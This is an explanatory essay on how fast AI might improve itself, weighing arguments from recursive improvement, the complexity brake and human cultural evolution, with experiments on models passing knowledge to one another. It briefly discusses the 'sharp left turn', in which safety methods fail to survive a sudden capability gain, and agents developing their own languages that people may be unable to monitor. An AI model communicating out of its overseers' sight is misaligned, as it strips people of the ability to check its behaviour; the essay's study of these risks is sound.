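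The other example is Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules or themselves. Eurisko became champion at a war game without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to enough new ones, even with Lenat helping weed out the bad rules.

Let *k* be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, on average. If *k* is less than 1, one initial improvement eventually leads to a total of

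1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

For the compiler, *k* is 0.2 and the series sums to 1.25. The sum is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. That was enough for the reaction to double in strength every two minutes, whereas with an average of 0.9994 it would have died away.

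A small difference in *k* can therefore decide whether self-improvement fades out or runs away. The history of genes and culture does not show what *k* would be for an AI, and *k* could rise or fall as the AI changes. Hanson similarly said that the ability to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it usefully.

### Other limits on the rate

Each later process also runs inside the earlier ones, as culture does in brains that genes built. AI developers need factories, power stations and people to run them, and these do not speed up just because a program thinks faster. If a share *a* of the time that a project takes becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

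1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If thinking became a thousand times as fast and other work stayed at the same speed, a project that was half thinking would go about twice as fast. One that was 90% thinking would go about ten times as fast, and one that was 99% thinking about 90 times.

People can shorten the slow part of a search, as the Wrights did with their wind tunnel. Yudkowsky expected a very capable AI to shorten it further by inventing tiny factories that build things molecule by molecule. That may be possible, but it is a prediction about engineering, and showing that culture is faster than genetic selection doesn't support it.

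Good ideas may also become harder to find. Open Philanthropy notes that it costs more and more to keep computer chips improving at the usual rate, though it adds that earlier slowdowns in history each ended with a burst of innovation. Even Hanson thought that an economy on his fast path would run into physical limits within a few decades.

The claim that nothing else will limit the rate is false if taken literally. But a forecast of rapid change could still rest on the weaker claim that other limits won't matter much until progress is already far faster than it is today. Only evidence about how people and machines do AI research can support the weaker claim.

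### The complexity objection

Some critics expect the search to become harder as the searcher improves. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves called this difficulty the "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's argument that human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three would take too long. Understanding the brain would require a huge acceleration in science, for which they saw no evidence. Copying a brain would require much of the same understanding, because a scan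 doesn't show how the parts behave. Building an equivalent from scratch would also be slow, they believed, because the complexity brake applies to AI research too.

The brake is Allen and Greaves's claim, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, that the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They say the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it, because evolution has refined each of its circuits separately. Another passage, in *Existential risk from AI*, connects this to AI with the claim that nobody can write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

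AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves offered no measurements of progress in either field. Slow progress towards a distant goal does not rule out reaching it by a particular date. Vinge had already described a similar failure in 1993, though he expected the opposite. In his scenario, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

The objection is stronger when it is about designing better minds rather than studying existing ones. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2.

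That calculation underestimates the human team, which has already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If designers at level 1 can build a mind at level 2, then by the same square law a mind at level *x* can build one at level 2√*x*. Each AI still improves on the last, but by a shrinking amount. The successive levels are 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and they approach 4 without reaching it.

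The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises. If it rises with intelligence to the power *p*, the levels approach 2^(*p*/(*p* − 1)):

| Power *p* | Highest level, with the human team at 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | About 2,000 |
| 1 or less | No ceiling |

In every row with a ceiling, each improvement is proportionally smaller than the last, as the complexity objection implies. With a power of 1.1, though, the slowdown comes so late that it would hardly reassure anyone worried about the result. Nobody knows the right power, or how to measure intelligence on a scale that would give the power a clear meaning.

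### How far culture answers the objection

Culture is good evidence that people don't always need to understand something deeply before they can make or improve it, though Allen and Greaves assume they do. The chains in Saral and colleagues' experiment improved even on random payoffs, which left nothing to understand. Cornish engineers improved their engines without a sound theory of heat, and Hadza bow makers make working bows even though they misjudge some of the trade-offs.

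In a related reply to Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) argues that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. This is only a partial answer, since Allen and Greaves had already objected that a scan leaves out how the parts behave. The history of tools gives a better answer because it doesn't depend on copying the brain. AI has come a long way since 2011 without a detailed theory of the brain.

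But people improved tools they couldn't explain mostly where they could test them easily, as with boats. Where the results were slow or unclear, as with bloodletting, culture did much worse. The example of culture therefore supports the reply only for qualities of an intelligent system that people can measure quickly and reliably, which include a program's speed at sorting a list but not the soundness of its advice on a thirty-year investment.

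Complexity also makes blind changes less useful, even when they are easy to test. Fisher's argument about mutations implies that large random changes to a design with many features almost never help, and that small ones achieve little each time. Culture did produce complicated things by small steps, but this often took centuries.

The axes and boats were also separate from the searcher. A blacksmith who forges a bad axe can still recognise a good one the next day. But if he changed his own judgement for the worse, he might prefer the bad axe and never notice the mistake. The belief about matching colours in the plant experiment had a similar effect.

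Changes to a searcher also usually take longer to test, because their value shows only in what the searcher later produces. A smith can try a new shape of axe every working day, about 300 a year. If he instead changes how he trains apprentices, and an apprenticeship lasts ten years, he will see four results in a forty-year career, and each result will also depend on the apprentice's talent. If most improvements to a society's way of searching are this hard to judge, we would expect schools and scientific institutions to develop slowly, as they did.

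Genetic selection, which built the brain, is one clear case of a process that improved searchers without understanding them. It counts against any claim that an intelligent system is too complex to improve blindly. But selection took hundreds of millions of years, and its test was survival, which a faulty brain could not alter by misjudging it. AI developers can copy part of this test by keeping the old version of a system and comparing it with the new one on tasks that neither version controls. This can be much faster than waiting for animals to live or die, provided that the tasks measure what the developers want to improve.

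## Whether the rise of humans predicts a sudden rise of AI

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same structure. For most of the time since the split, our ancestors had little more effect on the world than other apes did. Then people spread over the globe, built cities and went to the Moon. Some writers on AI conclude that a modest change to an AI system could also make it suddenly and enormously more capable. This analogy is based on a single past jump in ability, but the acceleration argument requires a series of jumps.

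Researchers disagree about what counts as sudden. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the rise of AI gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this test at length. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a gradual rise by Christiano's definition would be faster than any past growth in world output.

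### Better brains or the start of culture

One explanation of the human jump is that individual brains got better. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If people nevertheless became able to master so many new fields at once, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be enough to produce a very general ability. The other explanation is that brains improved more modestly, but enough for people to start building on one another's discoveries. The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI:

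| | Better individual brains | The start of cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| What could set off a jump in AI | A small change of design, or more computing power | A way for AI systems to keep, check and pass on what they discover |
| Where the jump would show | In one system tested alone | In many systems over time, as later ones build on earlier ones' work |
| Whether AI has already had it | Nothing in the explanation says | Partly, since AI systems learn from human writing |

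Some of the evidence favours culture as the explanation for the rise of humans. In tests, small children and chimpanzees do about equally well at simple physical puzzles, but the children are far better at learning from others. Human brains also reached about their present size long before farming began, and Franklin's men, who had brains of that size, could not work out how to live in the Arctic. But tests on toddlers don't show what an adult brain can do, and the brain's internal wiring can change without leaving much trace in fossil skulls.

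The explanations are also hard to separate because brains and culture probably evolved together. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023), an AI safety researcher, points out that people have evolved for some ten thousand generations under conditions that culture created. Modern children absorb knowledge much better than young chimpanzees do, but that ability may be a result of culture rather than what started it. He compares this with chihuahuas, which are harmless because of domestication, not because their ancestors were unusually harmless wolves.

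People who debated Kulveit's essay disagreed about when the jump happened. One put it near the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago. Another thought that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than its relatives, and that the sharper turn came with farming, about 12,000 years ago. The later date would fit a cultural explanation better, because people had large brains long before then.

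### What selection favoured

Christiano gave an influential answer to the analogy in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are poor at technology because selection hardly ever favoured the skills that technology requires. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at designing tools or preserving knowledge would have benefited little. Selection also can't favour a skill because it will help descendants many generations later, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. When circumstances changed and these skills became useful, they could improve very quickly.

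AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If a general ability to learn is valuable, they will want a weak version of it as soon as they can get one, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive. Usefulness should therefore rise fairly smoothly. Christiano accepts that features nobody is trying to improve can still change abruptly, as they often do in other technologies.

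Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because the difference between AI development and natural selection doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Whatever natural selection favoured, human history shows that a small change to a brain can add a very wide range of abilities. People could build nuclear plants with the same brains they had used to chip hand axes and outwit rivals. He adds that this took some new ways of thinking that required no change to the brain, so culture also played a part. Once an AI has the same kind of generality, its developers could make it a hundred times as large by using a hundred times as many chips.

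Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky agrees that developers who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve of progress from the one natural selection produced, and Christiano can accept that small changes can have wide effects. The question is how early developers will find such a change. If they find it while their systems are still weak, the first general AI will be unimpressive and will improve in public view. If they find it late, when they have far more computing power than the early versions needed, the same change could transform an already powerful system.

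Christiano also argued that cultural evolution should have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast, rather than when culture was already vastly faster. By the same reasoning, AI should take over AI research when it makes progress about as quickly as human researchers do. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory culture had overtaken genes. Nobody can say, because researchers have compared the speeds of genetic and cultural evolution for only a few kinds of trait, and mostly for recent periods.

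Even Christiano's smooth crossing could lead to very rapid change. He gives the example of AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again after six months, and again after three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the waiting times (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) add up to 12 months. Something would have to interrupt the pattern before then, since no real process becomes infinitely fast. So the two men disagree mainly about how much warning the world would get, and less about whether AI could improve very quickly.

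### Whether developers could miss something simple

Ngo doubted both parts of Christiano's answer. He put a 50% probability on the claim that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano's answer requires both claims, and they are independent, these estimates give it a 15% chance of being right. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden rise of AI, because he thought the questions were speculative and covered a small part of what matters.

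He considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Culture is of little use to animals whose general and social skills are well below ours (40%).
- Culture would be useful to them, but selection does not directly favour it (45%).
- The skills behind culture, such as language, are too complicated for such animals to evolve (15%).

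Only the claim that selection does not favour culture supports Christiano. It is somewhat plausible, because language is useless without a listener, and listeners can be deceived. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such problems, often starting within families. Ngo finds it odd that early culture would not have evolved this way too if it was even more useful. If instead culture is worthless until other skills are good enough, or impossible without them, an AI could also improve a great deal at once when its other skills reach that point, even if its developers choose sensible goals.

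In the discussion of his essay, Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate these possibilities. Someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing the ones that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. If the monkeys improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, the human jump came from what selection happened to favour. If they make a similar jump, the human jump came from the nature of the skills themselves. Ngo thought a similar jump slightly more likely.

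Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected the monkeys to improve more smoothly if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. He compared the human case with a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. Anyone who measured only algebra would see a sudden leap, but the student had been learning physics steadily. In Shah's view, developers could be as bad as natural selection at finding improvements and still make AI steadily more useful, as long as they test for usefulness.

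Each man's prediction follows from what he already believes about culture, so the monkeys do not settle the matter. They do show that Christiano's answer requires a breeder who can recognise the early signs. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI developers have the advantage of knowing what people can do, though Ngo replies that we still understand little about how human intelligence works.

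Researchers have overlooked major ideas before. Ngo's example is neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units that adjust as they learn. The field of AI largely dismissed them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, but they later became the basis of modern AI. Overlooking an idea can be more serious when computing power is growing, because some ideas improve output more on larger machines. Suppose output equals computing power raised to the power 0.3 with the usual method and 0.4 with an overlooked one. Switching methods then doubles output on a machine with a thousand units of computing power, but quadruples it on one with a million.

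Ngo is unsure whether most ideas in AI work like this. Some replace computing power, in which case growth in computing power would smooth out the effect of late discoveries. He also worries that developers may not be able to train for the skills they want, and may instead reward whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text, and the model developed abilities that nobody had trained for separately. Such abilities could appear as abruptly as culture did.

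One difference between AI and animals supports Christiano's view. An animal has to do everything needed for survival, but an AI that lacks an important skill can still be valuable if people supply that skill. A program that writes good code but can't judge what a customer wants is useful to a programmer who can. Its usefulness could therefore grow steadily, even if the missing skill arrives suddenly. Gaining that skill might still matter a great deal, because the program would then no longer need the programmer.

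### The channel that opened between generations

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human jump had a specific cause which AI development does not share. The "sharp left turn" in his title is a phrase from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. It means a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that the methods for keeping its behaviour safe do not survive. Pope reasons as follows:

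1. An animal learns an enormous amount during its life, far faster than selection can change the genes of its species.
2. When it dies, nearly all of that learning is lost. Only a slight change in the species' genes reaches the next generation.
3. Human culture lets each generation pass on part of what it has learned, so the fast process of learning in brains can build on its own results.
4. Progress therefore speeds up enormously, even if brains have hardly changed.
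5. AI training does not throw away the results of a fast process in this way, so it has no comparable reserve of wasted learning to release.

Pope illustrates the size of this reserve by supposing that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. That makes about 1.26 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, during which genetic selection takes a single step. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture still gains information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

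This is far more than the 1.5-fold to 300-fold differences researchers have measured, though they measured tools and geographic ranges rather than information. The estimate treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to one generation of selection across a whole population, which has no good justification. Many of the brain's adjustments are also just the animal relearning what its parents knew, such as how to walk. But Pope's argument does not depend on the exact figure. It requires that lifetime learning be much faster than selection and that most of what is learned be lost when the animal dies, and both are plausible.

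Pope's comparison with AI depends on how developers use their computing power. They could imitate evolution by training millions of small models, deleting each one and slightly adjusting the design of the next batch. That would be extremely wasteful, so they put most of their computing power into training a few large models. Each new model usually starts from scratch, so its predecessor's training is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Pope answers that the loss is small because each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would add about 11% to its effective computing power.

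This calculation leaves out what a model learns after its training, while people are using it. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and then opening a new chat, where the explanation was lost. A person would have remembered it. At least in such a system, the end of a conversation destroys learning much as an animal's death does. Keeping and combining the results of millions of conversations could make a large amount of learning available, though how much depends on how many of those results are new, correct and useful to anyone else.

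Pope describes two ways AI progress could still speed up sharply. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating once they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out data that would make them more capable, for example by running biological experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists can. Pope acknowledges that both resemble culture, because the output of one round becomes teaching material for the next. He expects them to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, and easier to study beforehand on existing systems. The history of human evolution can't confirm these predictions about AI.

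### A fixed advantage and a growing one

Kulveit objects that animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. They teach their young, hand down useful microbes, influence their offspring through hormones before birth, and leave behind structures such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have "mirror neurons", brain cells that respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. These make up about 10% of the cells in two regions of the brain, and Kulveit thinks they could let parents pass a great deal of information to their young. If such channels already existed, he doubts that a species could have made a huge gain by being the first to open one.

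Mirror neurons are weaker evidence than he suggests, since a cell that responds to an action does not show that the monkey can learn that action by watching. But his general point is right. Young chimpanzees learn from their mothers how to get food, so some of what the mothers learned survives after they die.

Pope answered that these channels have a roughly fixed capacity. They give every generation a better start, but the start does not improve from one generation to the next. Suppose that genes add one unit of useful information per generation. In one species, parents can also teach their young 20 units, and never more. In another, each generation passes on all the culture it inherited plus 5 units of its own. The table gives the total that each generation receives:

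| Generation | Genes alone | Genes and a fixed channel | Genes and a growing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 6,000 |

The fixed channel helps a lot at first, but by the thousandth generation it adds only 2% to what the genes provide. The growing channel makes information accumulate six times as fast as long as it keeps growing. Beaver dams and mothers' lessons therefore don't count against Pope's account unless the information they carry also increased over time.

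The two kinds of channel need not be different in kind. Suppose instead that each generation forgets a certain share of the culture it inherits and adds 5 units. The stock stops growing when people forget as much as they add:

stock = 5 / (share forgotten)

If they forget a quarter, it stops growing at 20 units, the same as the fixed channel. It stops at 250 if they forget 2% and at 500 if they forget 1%. Cutting the loss from 25% to 24% therefore adds less than one unit, while cutting it from 2% to 1% adds 250. A slow, steady improvement in copying fidelity could have had little visible effect for a very long time and then a large one. This is one way culture could have become valuable only after other skills had improved, as Ngo suggests.

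Kulveit was not persuaded that animals pass on little because they lack the capacity. They may be able to pass on more, but it may not be worth the effort. On his account, culture may have begun when ideas started to spread from each person to more than one other on average, as a disease does in an epidemic. Ideas could then evolve on their own, across many brains at once, and continue evolving after any one person died. This second search produced fire, language and trade, which were large gains in themselves.

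He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 binary digits lets our ancestors cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Apes in that world have plenty of capacity to pass on the string but don't know it. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and getting nearly all the digits right gives no benefit, so the gain comes all at once. Language may have been partly like this. Kulveit compares it to plugging modems into an old telephone line, which lets the same wires carry far more information.

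Real languages can't have been exactly like the spell, because a few words are useful without the rest. But Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on an exact match. Pope assumes that we understand why humans made their jump, and Kulveit denies that we do. If the cause was a discovery like symbolic language, AI systems might make a discovery of their own, such as a much better way to share what they have learned with one another.

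### Limits an AI might not have

Culture may also have mattered so much because individual people are so limited. A commenter on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano accepted that accumulated knowledge had made humans dominant, but saw no reason why an AI would need to accumulate it in the same way. People learn less easily as they age, and they die. They need sleep, can't copy themselves, and have to specialise because nobody has time to learn everything. An AI might avoid these limits, or do within a single mind what otherwise takes a civilisation. Yudkowsky called the comment, which partly imitated him, a pretty good model of his views.

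If this is right, humans' need for culture is little reassurance about AI. Culture allowed mortal, forgetful people to carry out a search that none of them could finish alone, and a system that does not die or forget could carry it out faster. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the great change was from no accumulation to some. On this view, an AI that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people would be a valuable addition to the human economy, but would not leave it behind as humans left chimpanzees behind.

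An AI would still have some of the limits that made culture necessary. Many discoveries depend on trying things in different places and seeing what happens. In Henrich's model, a skill improves partly because learners make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one AI would make less varied mistakes than a thousand people, unless the copies had different experiences or instructions.

The commenter who listed people's limits, and whom Yudkowsky praised, also tried to use prehistory to forecast AI progress. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, and life about 3.77 billion years ago. If the 65 years of AI research up to 2021 correspond to the whole history of life, the time from *Homo erectus* to us corresponds to about twelve and a half days. If they correspond to the roughly 60 million years of primate evolution, the same period corresponds to more than two years. The forecast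 depends on the starting point, and nothing in biology shows which one is right.

### Choosing what to pass on

Passing on more information does not help if most of it is wrong. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain and AI safety, argues that Pope explains only part of what made human progress possible. People produce and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those. Pope's comparison is mainly about how much information is passed on. Byrnes thinks AI will make its most important gain when it can do all three.

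He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them any new information. They can do this because they notice when an idea doesn't make sense, and this judgement improves with practice. AI systems can learn in a similar way where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a game of chess. No such checker exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business.

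Byrnes sees some truth in the reply that people don't make much progress in those fields either, except when reality corrects them, but he thinks it is overstated. In every science, some researchers have learned far more than others from the same number of experiments, because they had better ideas about what to test. Pope's forecast could therefore be too cautious if it measures an AI's progress by how much new data it gathers.

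In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet have all three parts to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake while working on a problem, but did not then correct their permanent knowledge, as a person or the editors of a textbook would. He warned that this could change very soon. If he is right, a jump is possible even if the amount of information that passes between systems stays the same, and developers could watch for it by checking whether AI systems' corrections start to accumulate.

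AI might still develop good judgement gradually. A system that accepts good ideas only slightly more often than bad ones would accumulate mistakes almost as fast as knowledge, and people would have to remove the mistakes. As its judgement improved, it would need less help. Whether this would feel sudden depends on how quickly its judgement improves, and on whether the remaining errors, even if rare, ruin long chains of reasoning. If each step in an argument is right 99% of the time, an argument of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%.

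### Which disagreements concern prehistory

Pope later described the dispute over evidence in terms of probabilities, and a small calculation shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the details of prehistory. Suppose someone is 30% confident that processes like evolution and AI training generally tend to produce sudden jumps, and assume that such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. If humans had only a 10% chance of making their jump without it, learning that they did should raise this confidence to 81%. But if the start of culture had an 80% chance of causing a jump anyway, confidence should rise only to 35%.

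Pope thinks the human jump had a close to 100% chance of happening even without a general tendency toward such jumps, so it gives us almost no evidence about AI. Kulveit objects that nobody knows enough about the origin of culture to be so confident. Archaeology, genetics and experiments with apes could narrow this down, for example by showing whether tools began to improve faster after a change in brains or only after groups became larger and better connected. The disputes over how much information animals could pass on, and over why chimpanzees never developed language, are also about prehistory.

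Even complete knowledge of human origins would not settle whether AI developers will reward general skills from the start, as Christiano and Shah claim, or will overlook something or reward the wrong thing, as Ngo worries. It also would not settle whether AI systems can preserve what they learn in use, judge their own ideas and speed up AI research. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a small change to a brain made humans general, developers could find the equivalent change early, while their systems are weak. AI could also rise suddenly by one of the routes Pope describes, even if he is right that culture caused the human jump.

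The rise of humans shows that a process with no foresight can produce a very large gain in ability from fairly small changes to a brain. It is much weaker evidence about how suddenly AI will improve, because it is only one case, its cause is uncertain, and AI systems have learned from human culture from the beginning.

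## Whether AI research has the features that made culture fast

Culture outpaced genes because many people tried things, copied what worked, combined ideas from different sources and could often see the results quickly. AI research may have more of each advantage than any human community. If so, these advantages would be a better reason to expect rapid progress than the series of earlier speed-ups, because they make a search faster.

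### Models as carriers of culture

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a model is less like a mind than like print or a market, which let people use what others have found out. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. A model similarly condenses text, and can also rework it, such as by turning ornate prose into plain language. Tens of thousands of people then rate the model's answers, which adds more human judgement.

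Farrell and colleagues argue that models transmit knowledge well but don't discover much. They point out that imitation would be useless if nobody innovated, and that people innovate by acting on the world and revising their beliefs. They expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new.

If models mainly recombine inherited knowledge, their progress depends on how many useful combinations people have missed and on how much new knowledge people keep supplying. The missed combinations could take a long time to exhaust. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute much of human invention to recombination too, and a model has read about far more fields than any inventor. But reading alone could not have revealed magnetism before anyone had observed it.

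Between 2019 and 2025, small models gained more from better training text, which they inherit, than from better-designed training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published training recipe with each year's public collection of text, and tested the resulting models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The text had improved because people gathered more of it and filtered it better. However, the training runs were small, and some recipes help only in large ones.

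Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. If a program can grade the attempts, as with code or mathematics problems, the model learns from its own trials. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

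Farrell and colleagues' March 2025 description fits this second stage less well. A model can carry culture and also do its own searching, much like a potter who learned nearly everything she knows from other people.

### The number of trials

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games and then from millions of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became even stronger. When trials are this easy to run, a program can do without inherited knowledge.

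In a small experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave people and a learning program five minutes each to practise a puzzle. The people got through six examples and the program 1,000.

Many trials are less useful if they resemble one another. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 independent attempts will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. But copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. If the correlation between their results is 0.8, the best of 1,000 copies will be only about 1.45 standard deviations above average, no better than the best of eight or nine independent attempts.

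The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the correlation must vary greatly between tasks. Developers can reduce it by giving the copies different instructions or by using several different models. A community of people already has some of this variety because its members have led different lives.

A system that can run many trials can also try many separate problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Human mathematicians specialise, so a problem that a fairly simple idea would solve can stay unsolved for years until the right person looks at it.

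### Copying from machines to people

An AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, so every copy is as skilled as the original. People usually lose some skill when they learn a craft from one another, and in Henrich's model that loss is why small populations forget difficult skills.

Copying the file doesn't help people or differently built models, though. They need an explanation, a demonstration or training data, and each of these can leave something out.

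Go players have learned a great deal from machines in this way. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the professionals made significantly better decisions, and played previously unseen moves more often, after programs surpassed human players. Brinkmann and colleagues note that chess grandmasters have picked up strategic ideas from a program after studying only a few examples.

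Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such discoveries last. Its 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked points, and each of their ten moves won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were programs. Players in later generations saw how well five members of the previous generation had done and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program.

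In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In all 15 populations with programs, someone in the next generation learned it from the programs, and people in nine of these populations still used it in the last generation.

The other six populations lost it within three more handovers. If the chance of survival was the same at each handover, it was about 84%, so half of the populations would lose the strategy in roughly four handovers. That is a high rate of loss for an idea that fits in one sentence. But these populations were tiny, and the experimenters didn't show the strategies participants wrote down to the next generation.

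People may never learn some machine discoveries. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but Brinkmann and colleagues point out that it has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. Biologists can use its predictions, but if they lost the program, they would lose much of their ability to predict protein shapes.

### Copying from machine to machine

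Models can also teach one another. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language-model agents, which are models that act and communicate with little human help, developed new languages. Only fairly strong models could develop one, but weaker models could then learn some of these languages, which they could not have constructed alone. This looks like the beginning of cumulative culture. It could also be dangerous, because people may be unable to monitor agents that communicate in their own language.

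Something can be passed on without being improved. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied agents in a simulated world where they could make artefacts, extend earlier ones and set up institutions. Development continued only if the population stayed viable, the agents didn't have too much to keep track of, the artefacts remained available as a shared memory, and the agents balanced creativity with survival. Otherwise, societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work, even with more capable agents.

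A collection of artefacts can grow even as the artefacts get worse. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) measured improvement more directly, using mathematics problems. A mixed population of small models proposed solutions, checked one another's work, stored the ones that passed and then trained on them. The models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points on average over their original versions and came closer to the performance of models at least 17 times their size.

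Zhuang disabled parts of the system and found that the checking mattered most. This fits Byrnes's view that progress depends on selecting good ideas as well as passing them on. But mathematics is well suited to checking, because a model can often recognise a wrong solution even when it can't correct it. If all the models share a mistaken belief, they could approve one another's errors, much as players in the plant experiment kept advising one another to match the colours.

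### New combinations and new ideas

People have to meet, travel or read one another's work to combine their ideas, and no one can read more than a tiny part of what has been written. A model is trained on writing from nearly every field. Farrell and colleagues doubt that models should be seen as minds, but they think models could reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see. They suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, which would also counteract the tendency towards uniformity.

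In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If drawing on earlier work in this way is recombination, then recombination solved a problem that people had long failed to solve. Calling a process recombination tells us little about its limits, at least in a field with a large stock of reliable results.

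The evidence from AI research is more mixed. Participants in the nanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and each record builds on earlier ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the contest as a public record of cumulative research. People made one of the deepest contributions in October 2024, when they introduced a training method called Muon and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. More recently, AI systems have helped with four improvements.

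In January 2026 an AI method also produced a version of a program used in AlphaFold that was over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was similar to the best human one "but executed better". Improvements of this kind can add up, and they have contributed much to human technology, but they are less likely than a method like Muon to give later researchers something new to build on.

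### Programs that improve programs

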